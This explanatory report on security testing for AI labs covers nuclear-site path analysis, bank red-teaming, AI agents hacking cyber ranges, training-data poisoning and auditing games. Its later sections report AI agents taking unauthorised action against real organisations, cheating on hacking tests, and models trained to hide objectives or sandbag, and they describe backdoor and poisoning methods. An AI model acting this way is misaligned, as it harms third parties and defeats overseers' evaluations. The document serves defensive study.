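A fence alarm, like a limit on copying, works the same way on spies and honest people, so testers don't need to know how real thieves behave. Over about half a century, engineers who protect nuclear sites have learned to combine measurements of alarms, barriers and guards into an estimate of whether an intruder would succeed. They also stage mock attacks to check how guards would respond.

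### Detection that comes in time

Physical protection relies on alarms and cameras to detect an intruder, walls and locks to delay them, and guards to respond. Delay helps only after detection. If an intruder spends ten minutes cutting through a wall and the first alarm is on the far side, those ten minutes give the guards no extra time to respond.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), course material from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls this the principle of timely detection. An alarm counts only if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. The last alarm on the route that meets this condition is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm up to and including that point detects the intruder. If those alarms detect with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,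 and work independently, it is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ).

The guards who arrive must then win, meaning that the intruder surrenders, flees, is captured, or dies. The system's effectiveness on that route is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards win.

Intruders can choose their route, so analysts have to consider every route. They draw the site as a set of nested areas around the target and list every door, fence, wall and duct between one area and the next. A typical nuclear facility has hundreds of routes, and an intruder can try each by force, stealth or deceit. The site's security is only as effective as it is along the weakest route. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method developed at Sandia that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. Later software ranks all the routes at once.

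### An intruder at a data centre

Suppose an intruder wants to attach a small device to a server in Larkfield's data centre, and the guards need 300 seconds to reach the server after an alarm.

| Alarm | Chance of detection | Time the intruder still needs | Would the guards arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 420 seconds | Yes, with 120 seconds to spare |
| Outer door | 0.8 | 330 seconds | Yes, with 30 seconds to spare |
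| Server cage | 0.9 | 90 seconds | No, they would be 210 seconds late |

The cage alarm doesn't count, even though it is the best one. The fence alarm has a 0.5 chance of missing the intruder and the door alarm a 0.2 chance, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.90. If the guards stop the intruder 80% of the time once they arrive, effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. If an insider disables the door alarm, only the fence alarm still counts, and effectiveness falls to 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40, which raises the intruder's chance of success from 28% to 60%.

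The calculation also helps Larkfield decide what to buy. A perfect alarm on the cage would not raise effectiveness. A stronger cage that took another four minutes to open would make the existing cage alarm useful, provided the alarm went off when the intruder started breaking in. Effectiveness would rise to 0.79. It would still be 0.76 if an insider disabled the door alarm, so the insider's help would make little difference.

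The result is fragile, however, because the door alarm leaves guards only 30 seconds to spare. If their response times follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 seconds and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, they will miss the 330-second deadline about one time in six, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.90 to about 0.84. The alarms may also fail together. RAND cites a 2021 hack that exposed 150,000 security cameras, including some in jails and Tesla factories. An attacker who could switch off both the fence and door alarms over the network would reduce Larkfield's effectiveness to zero. Sandia researchers have long studied how cyber and physical security overlap. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) compares ways to include both in one calculation.

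Sandia's instructors teach students to multiply the chance that guards interrupt an intruder on a given route by a crude estimate of the guards' chance of winning, though they call this method "now-discredited". They teach it because simulating each attack in detail, as analysts do in practice, would take too long in a classroom. One problem with the method is that it counts an alarm fully if it leaves the guards enough time to respond and ignores it otherwise. Snell (2014), also at Sandia, instead assigns each alarm a probability that the guards arrive in time and a probability that they win. In an example with five alarms, where the third leaves the guards about as much time as they need, this gives an effectiveness of 0.56. The simpler method would give 0.77 if the third alarm counted and 0.37 if it didn't.

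Sites without good data often rate each alarm's chance of detection as low, medium or high instead of giving a number, which can be worse. Under a common rule, a route gets the rating of its best alarm. Snell points out that a route with six alarms, each with a 35% chance of detecting an intruder, would be rated low, although the chance that at least one of them works is 92%. Performance tests, in which people try to get past the actual sensors, give better figures.

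### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

A force-on-force exercise is a mock attack on a guarded site that tests the alarms, barriers and guards together. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, holds one at every operating nuclear power plant every three years.

Inspectors first spend a week touring the plant, talking through possible attacks over a model of the site, and writing scenarios aimed at its weak points, with advice from active-duty special operations troops. The mock attackers then have two weeks to rehearse, during which plant staff can object to anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat, the adversary the plant must be able to defend against. In the exercise week, the two sides fight with blank ammunition and laser equipment that registers hits, while controllers act as referees. A separate shift of guards protects the real plant. The attackers win if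 they reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that its actual loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors ran 33 exercises in 2025, two of them at a plant that handles highly enriched uranium. The defence was effective in 30 and ineffective in two. One result was marginal, meaning that the guards prevented disaster but the attackers reached some of the equipment they needed. From 2018 to 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year. The NRC gave the resulting findings its lowest rating for significance, and it keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers.

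Two failures in 33 doesn't mean that a real attack would succeed 6% of the time. The inspectors design the scenarios to exploit weaknesses, which makes the exercises harder to defend against than an average attack might be. But unlike in a real attack, the plant knows when the exercise will happen, and some of its staff receive the attackers' plan to prepare the simulations.

NRC staff wrote in 2026 that NRC-led exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a plant's security plans, even after many earlier inspections. The NRC nevertheless plans to stop running them after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked it to end the NRC-led exercises. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*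 (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, compares the replacement to "a professional wrestling match".

The NRC has not yet worked out the details of the change, but Lyman's worry about conflicts of interest is well founded. The industry already manages the mock attack teams under NRC supervision. In NRC-led exercises, the agency supplies the laser equipment and writes the scenarios with little involvement from the plant. NRC staff acknowledge that these protections don't apply when the agency only observes a plant's own exercise.

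### Guards who knew what was coming

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, has seen how such exercises can go wrong. In June 2003, guards at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores enriched uranium, defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

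The investigation that followed, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), found that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The guards denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors judged the results unreliable.

The inspectors also interviewed more than thirty current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion. They also said guards had parked trucks to use as cover, and stronger guards had replaced weaker ones for the day. Some guards had reportedly taken the batteries out of the equipment that registered hits, or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors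 considered the testimony credible, although they found no documents to prove it and the two employees accused of leaking information denied doing so.

If the plan for an exercise leaks, the exercise doesn't measure the site's normal security. If Larkfield's guards knew the target and waited a minute away from the server, all three alarms would count and the probability of interruption would be 0.99. That result would not apply to guards who start 300 seconds away.

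Similar problems recurred. In 2012 an inspector at Y-12 found a copy of a test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The Center for Public Integrity reported that examiners had given the Energy Secretary's bodyguards advance notice of tests in 2011 and 2012 and drilled them on the answers.

The company that guarded Y-12 in 2003 had also helped plan the exercise, and the inspectors recommended reconsidering that arrangement. An AI company should keep its guards and their employer out of the planning. It should also write down the expected result beforehand. At Y-12, a prediction that the guards would lose twice gave the manager more reason to be suspicious when they defeated every mock attack.

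### The break-in at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that several alarms went off and the guards knew immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera and missed the trespassers even though they appeared in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the trespassers hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive stayed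 in the car to answer a phone call and didn't notice the trespassers until they walked up and surrendered.

Two months earlier, an official assessment had found that the systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but it had examined only the alarm system. An alarm counts as detection only if someone then recognises what caused it. Snell therefore treats sensing and assessment as separate probabilities. If a sensor reacts to 90% of intruders but guards correctly interpret only one alarm in ten, the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A senior security official told the inspectors that false alarms and an overreliance on temporary fixes may have made the guards complacent.

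The site was also less able to delay an intruder because it had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building, which some officials blamed on the budget. Managers had missed the warning signs partly because their reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A test of Larkfield's data centre should therefore use the guards on duty and the equipment in its current condition, including any broken cameras.

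### Buildings that hold model weights

RAND sets physical requirements for AI companies at each of its security levels, and every level includes the measures below it.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and access | Guards or locks at all times; frequent searches for intruders | More guards and electronic security; detailed logs of all access | Much heavier guarding; supervision of everyone who enters |
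| Hidden devices | Routine, meticulous searches for unauthorised devices | No devices near the machines that store weights | Rigorous device inspections; hardware with most communication disabled |
| Leaked signals | — | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks using leaked signals | Advanced protection, such as added noise and time delays |
| Physical testing | Penetration tests of entry and buildings | Red-teaming of physical security | As at level 4 |

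Leaked signals are the radio waves, sounds and other traces that equipment gives off. RAND cites research on working out what someone types from the sound of the keyboard, and on sending data out of an isolated computer through its internal speaker. Such channels are usually slow, so they threaten small secrets more than large files. At an assumed 20 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds to leak, while two terabytes of weights would take about 25,000 years. But a thief who had obtained an encrypted copy of the weights another way could use a leaked key to decrypt it.

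Many companies rent computers in other companies' buildings. RAND considers a standard cloud provider's data centre secure enough for level 2, but the higher levels require more. A tenant has to negotiate with the owner, preferably before signing the lease, for the right to hire extra guards, search the building for hidden devices or stage a break-in. Where several companies rent space in one building, strangers may also have legitimate reasons to be near the servers.

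If Larkfield keeps its weights in two data centres that each have an effectiveness of 0.72 and a third with 0.40, a well-informed intruder will choose the third. RAND warns that a forgotten backup or a researcher's temporary copy can undo otherwise thorough protection in the same way. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, where a data centre's guards can't protect them.

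### Data centres designed for secrecy

Building a secure data centre from scratch may be easier than improving an ordinary one. In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build a level 5 facility today with proven technologies. The proposed facility would only run models that had already been trained. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The designers would check the most critical parts with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how a component behaves.

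Such a facility would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and few visitors. The researchers therefore recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. This partly answers Thiergart's question from the year before about whether a company could run models at level 5 at all. The facility doesn't protect the place where the company trains the model, which needs more people and software that can change, so a thief could go there instead.

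Thiergart also doubted that AI companies could adopt the government's methods in full. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. If engineers work elsewhere, an exercise has to cover their offices and their connections to the data centre as well as the servers.

Thiergart and colleagues argue in their draft standard that companies must plan level 5 buildings years in advance because they can't add the necessary features at short notice. Path analysis helps because Sandia's analysts can calculate the probability of interruption early in the design. Larkfield could learn from the drawings that its cage alarm would come too late, while moving a wall would still cost almost nothing.

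### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The biggest difference is that copying leaves the original in place. Someone stealing uranium has to get out with it, so guards have a second chance to stop the theft, and the operator can discover a loss by checking its stock. If Larkfield's intruder sends the weights out electronically, guards can't intercept them at the gate, and a stock check won't show that anything was taken. The definition of success also has to change, because guards at a nuclear plant have succeeded if the attackers flee, but that isn't enough at Larkfield if the intruder has already sent out a copy.

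The time needed to copy the weights can still delay an intruder. Writing two terabytes to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second takes 2,000 seconds, so guards who arrive within 300 seconds of the start would interrupt it. An intruder using ten such drives at once would need 200 seconds. Pulling out the company's own drives would be faster, but RAND's level 2 already requires encrypted storage, so the intruder couldn't read them without the key.

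A hidden device can continue the theft after the intruder has left, so stopping it depends on how soon someone finds the device. OpenAI's staff found the hidden recorder within about two days, but may still have missed weeks of earlier recording. Suppose a device in Larkfield's data centre needs ten days to capture an encryption key, and staff search every 30 days with a 50% chance of finding it each time. If the intruder plants it on a random day, the chance of finding it in time is only one in six. Weekly searches would raise that to about 61%. But if an insider reveals the 30-day schedule, the intruder can plant the device just after a search and capture the key before the next one, so the searches should be irregular.

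Other thieves never set off a physical alarm. A hacker abroad doesn't cross the fence, and a bribed engineer has a badge that opens the doors. Sandia's course analyzes insiders acting alone separately, working through what each could reach and which safeguards they could bypass. Larkfield's figure of 0.72 therefore applies only to an intruder on one route into one building, not to the safety of its weights as a whole. Larkfield's red team should also hide a harmless device among the servers and count the days until somebody finds it.

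## How do testers imitate a state's hackers?

The figure for Larkfield's data centre doesn't apply to a hacker working from abroad, who never crosses its fence. To imitate that hacker, testers attack a company's computers while its staff defend them. Banks run these tests most regularly, because financial regulators in Britain and the European Union expect it.

### Attacking a bank with its permission

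In the British scheme, CBEST, accredited outside firms attack a bank's live systems using the methods of its most likely enemies. The European Central Bank maintains the European equivalent, TIBER-EU. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025 and requires selected financial institutions to go through such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). DORA calls it a "threat-led penetration test", which is confusing because it is a full red-team exercise.

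The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows up to six months for preparation. The bank being tested lists its critical functions, normally ten at most, and the systems they depend on. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal such as reading confidential data or altering a record. The testers may reach the flags through any part of the bank's network, including systems not on the list, as a real attacker would.

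An outside intelligence firm then studies the bank using public sources, criminal forums and government information, and reports which groups threaten it and how they operate. The firm and the red team turn the report into attack scenarios. DORA's technical standards require the attack to last at least twelve weeks. The red team attacks live systems because a copy built for the test would lack the bank's real staff and its accumulated mistakes. A careless tester could crash a payment system or expose customers' data, so the bank has to check beforehand that it can restore everything from backups.

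Afterwards, both sides write reports and meet for a replay, where they go through the attack step by step and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also work together on attacks and defences, which is called purple teaming because it combines the red team with the defenders' blue team. The ECB made purple teaming compulsory in its 2025 update. Banks don't pass or fail the test, which probably makes them more candid, but it also means that outsiders learn very little about a bank's security from knowing that it completed a TIBER test.

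### Why the defenders are not told

Only a control team of a few trusted people at the bank knows about the test. The blue team, which is everyone else at the bank and its suppliers, finds out at the end. Defenders who expected an attack would read their logs more carefully than usual, so the test would measure how well they work when warned. Guards at Y-12 watched simulations of the attacks before their test, which made its results worthless for the same reason.

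The control team also keeps the exercise from causing a real emergency. One of its members needs to be near the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, so that the defenders don't call the police about the bank's own test. The team can halt the test at any time, but if it steps in at the first alarm, it won't learn how the defenders would have responded. It also has to be able to tell the testers' activity from a real break-in during the same three months.

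A test manager from the supervising authority monitors the whole test and can refuse to certify it if someone leaks it or cheats. The largest banks are not allowed to use their own employees as the red team because, according to the ECB, internal testers already know which alarms exist, while a foreign intelligence service would have to find out.

### Copying a known group

Sinha and colleagues call adversary emulation, which means imitating a particular attacker's behaviour, the defining feature of red-teaming. Testers usually work from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE maintains. It groups known methods by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, staying in, finding passwords or sending data out. It also lists the methods that published investigations attribute to named groups, including many that governments have linked to intelligence services.

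The testers choose a group that would plausibly want what the company has. They take its reported methods from the catalogue, arrange them in the order an intrusion would need, and carry out a harmless version of each. For every step they record whether the defences blocked it, raised an alert, only logged it or missed it. The company needs a better alarm for steps that were only logged, since it already has the evidence, and a new source of data for steps that left no trace.

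A simple count of detected steps can mislead. Suppose Larkfield's defences detect 16 of 20 steps but only log the first eight of those, without raising an alert. If the copy of the weights leaves at step 12 and the first alert comes at step 13, the alert is too late to stop it, just as the alarm on Larkfield's server cage was too late.

A more basic weakness of both the catalogue and the court cases is that they contain only what victims noticed and somebody published, so a state's best methods are the least likely to be in them. The ECB tells testers to combine the methods of several relevant groups rather than simply repeat past attacks. That helps, as long as the testers follow the IAEA's rule and combine only what one real service could plausibly have.

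### Five months without an alarm

The US government has published a few of its own results. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, runs long, unannounced exercises in which its team plays a hostile state attacking another federal agency. In July 2024 CISA described an exercise that began in early 2023 at an unnamed agency. The team got in partly through a known flaw that already had a fix. The agency took more than two weeks to install the fix after the team told its few contacts there about the flaw. The team then reached the agency's most important systems and, from there, the network of a partner organisation. The agency's defenders noticed nothing for about five months, until the covert phase ended and the team began working with them openly.

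In an earlier assessment, carried out in 2022 and published in 2023, CISA tested a large critical infrastructure operator with several sites. The defenders again failed to notice the team, even after it deliberately made its activity more conspicuous to provoke a response. However, a second login check kept the team out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could reach another.

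CISA chooses which assessments to publish, presumably for their lessons, so two bad results can't be used to estimate how often organizations fail. They show that a team imitating a state may not need the state's rarest tools. Larkfield should test whether it can stop common methods before paying a team to imitate rarer ones.

### What a state has that testers lack

If ordinary methods fail, testers have fewer options than a state's hackers. They seldom have a stock of zero-days, and they haven't spent years hiding devices and software in the company's equipment. The law and their contract also restrict them. The ECB says the contract should prohibit bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Testers need a supplier's agreement to test its systems, so the ECB advises banks to include that permission in their supplier contracts.

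An assumed-breach test gets round some of this by giving the testers access that a real adversary is presumed able to get. Larkfield's adversary has zero-days for two widely used programs, so the control team can give the testers a working account on a machine that runs one of them, as if the flaw had let them in. It can also give them a volunteer engineer's account to represent access gained by bribing an engineer. In European tests, the control team may also give testers who get stuck partway a "leg-up", such as a password, so that one strong early barrier doesn't use up the whole twelve weeks.

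A test that starts with a foothold measures only what happens after the attacker is inside. Suppose a state has a one in five chance of getting a foothold at Larkfield within a year, and testers who start with one reach the weights half the time. The chance of theft is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The exercise measured the 50%, but the 20% is still a guess. A manager who dismisses the result because "they would never have got in" is relying entirely on that guess.

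Giving testers access also does not fully reproduce a real attack. The testers skip the break-in, which might have set off an alarm. But using an account leaves records, whereas a hardware implant might leave none. The control team could switch off monitoring on one machine to represent the implant, but it would have to guess how much a real one could hide.

Patience is probably the hardest trait for testers to imitate. Suppose an attack takes 20 slightly odd actions, and Larkfield's alarm goes off when one account produces five in a month. Testers who must finish in twelve weeks average about seven a month, so they get caught. A state that spreads the same actions over a year averages fewer than two a month and never triggers the alarm. Larkfield would be reassured by the test, even though the testers were caught only because they had to rush. It could easily check for this by working out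 whether the alarm would still have gone off if the same actions had been further apart.

### An AI breaks into a hardened network

Until recently, a red team's skill and working hours also limited what it could imitate. AI is quickly removing that limit. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

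AISI then spent five months on a harder one called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

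| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do on its ranges.

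Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate on it were 78%, all twelve runs would succeed only about one time in twenty. But every run used the same network with the same weaknesses, so the results are much weaker evidence about any other network.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the network had automatic protection but no people or AI watching for intruders and responding. One standard Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers this equivalent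 to starting with a foothold, though the models still had no passwords. The error in effect made this an assumed-breach test, and AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately on the next version.

The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved it. I think the lack of defenders is the most important caveat, because a major purpose of a red-team exercise is to find out whether anyone notices the attack.

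### AI as a member of the red team

AI can supply some of the zero-days that testers lack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top tier, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for it. A state can keep its flaws secret and reuse them, but a responsible tester has to report any flaw found this way to the software's maker, who will fix it. The tester would therefore need a new one for each exercise.

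AI agents also break rules that human testers would lose their contracts for breaking. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. That rate, about 8%, would be alarming for a team working inside a bank. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised attacks through suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did, though only in simulations.

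AISI also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An agent that captures the flag by exploiting a quirk of the exercise shows nothing about the company's defences, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did. Because agents may cheat, a written instruction to stay in scope isn't enough for an AI red team on live systems. The team also needs limits it can't get around, such as a network connection that reaches only the systems in scope.

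### What states already do with AI

To imitate a state's hackers today, testers also have to copy their use of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used the company's Claude models to spy on more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The company links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic bases this careful but unproven attribution on the operator's methods, choice of targets and use of Russian, together with public reporting.

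The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines. When a security product recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents altered and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected. An exercise that replays a group's old tools mostly tests whether the company can recognise them, which is of little use against an attacker who can replace them within hours. Testers should change their own tools whenever the defenders catch one, and count how many rounds the defenders can keep up.

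Testers still can't lawfully copy everything the group did. To reach particular travellers, it broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels, and a red team can't do that to a company that hasn't agreed to the exercise. Larkfield could approximate this attack by giving the testers a volunteer's laptop for a night, as if its owner had connected to a compromised network while travelling.

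Anthropic sees only the misuse it catches on its own models, so its account shows that at least one apparent state group works like this, but not how many do. The group used Anthropic's ordinary models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved the company's most capable models.

### When skill is cheap

RAND's scale ranks attackers largely by how many skilled people they have and how much they can spend. Anthropic now argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. In one criminal case Anthropic reports, the attackers used a single stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Other attackers broke into one software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers.

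The cost of an attempt may matter even more than the skill behind it, because many attempts that each have a small chance of success can add up to a large risk. Only a well-funded adversary could once afford twenty operations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, twenty would cost $3,360, well within the $10,000 that RAND allows its second-lowest class of attacker. Real attempts would cost more, and a run of noisy failures might alert the defenders, but a company can no longer assume that a poorly funded attacker gets only one try.

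There is a good case that the old ranking still mostly holds in practice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using software written for red teams. But the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses involved are new, and that the tools give attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. This can be reconciled with the original research on Zero Energy because the NCSC was describing criminals with cheap open models and resold access, while AISI was testing one of the strongest models in existence with its safeguards off.

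It is uncertain how long that difference will last. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, criminals could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by around mid-2027. However, AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability. AI also helps defenders, since software makers are now finding and fixing record numbers of flaws. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

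AI has done much less to make the other advantages of RAND's top attacker classes easier to acquire. A model can't compel a telephone company to hand over calls, tamper with a server on its way from the factory, or offer an engineer's family a new life abroad. Access that took a state ten years to build still takes about ten years. I would therefore keep RAND's scale for these powers but stop using it to infer technical skill. Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors looked out of reach for criminals in 2024. Any that were out of reach only because they required rare expertise need to be scored again.

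This means Larkfield should change its weaker opponents more than its strong one. Its OC4 adversary already had a hundred people and $10 million, so AI mainly makes it faster. A criminal group in Larkfield's next exercise should have the technical ability once reserved for states, and dozens of attempts instead of three. It should still have no wiretaps or implants, and it should have a bribed engineer only if it could plausibly afford the bribe.

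## How can an exercise test for tampering with a model?

Larkfield's adversary wants a copy of the newest model and has agreed in writing not to alter it. Another adversary might change the weights in place, so that Larkfield's customers run the altered version. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that adds subtle security flaws only when it recognises American software. Spies who want to weaken software today have to attack one program at a time, but by tampering with a popular coding model they could reach everyone who uses it.

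### What a change might do, and who could make it

The most familiar kind of tampering is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. A secret loyalty is broader, because the model covertly favours one person or government, possibly in situations the attacker never specified. An attacker could also weaken the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or quietly damage the company's research. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by changing code. The allegation is thinly documented, but it describes sabotage by a junior employee without a break-in.

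Tampering can be harder to detect than theft of weights because it doesn't require moving terabytes of data out of the building. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in testing unless a tester happens to supply the trigger. Even a change that is always active can look like ordinary error. For example, if a coding model normally leaves a security flaw in 5% of its tasks and an attacker raises that to 6%, testers would have to check about 8,000 tasks from the altered model and 8,000 from a clean version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

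Outsiders can tamper with a model by publishing poisoned text and hoping that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters. An insider can read the filters and reach the mostly private data used in the later stages of training, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect gets less scrutiny than text from the web. Tampering may also look like routine work, since engineers change data and code as part of their job. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls.

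Confirmed attacks are scarce. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models in public repositories had found no coordinated campaign. But Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, whose text in public code repositories ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get past its safeguards.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents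 made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Reading a sample of the data would probably not reveal so few documents. If that model's training text contained 260 million documents, someone who read 100,000 of them chosen at random would have about a 9% chance of finding any of the 250.

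However, the planted behaviour was very simple, since the models only produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. In smaller experiments on models that had already completed their main training, the trigger made them comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training would survive the safety training that follows it in a real product, although further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor in one of their tests. They also did not test whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code in particular circumstances, takes more poisoned documents to plant.

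The experiments stopped at models with 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. Even so, developers should stop treating the volume of their data as a protection.

### The auditing game

A company can test whether it would notice tampering by having one team alter a model under controlled conditions and another team look for the change without knowing what it is. Researchers call this an auditing game. The rules set how long the auditors have and what they can see: only the model's answers, its weights and internal activity, or its training data as well.

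Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the system grading its answers would reward, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams investigating the model had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access, but later experiments also showed that questioning alone can miss a great deal.

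Auditors can detect sabotage by a model that makes no effort to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when combining thousands of conversations.

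AISI made the task harder by giving harmless models odd habits that auditors could mistake for tampering, such as overusing double negatives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which used five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their internal activity, the auditors had classified only one correctly. They had missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

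More encouragingly, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both altered models in the same game. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at restoring abilities than at identifying which models had been altered. Taylor and colleagues warn that these artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than those a model hides without being made to.

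### Larger tests and narrower secrets

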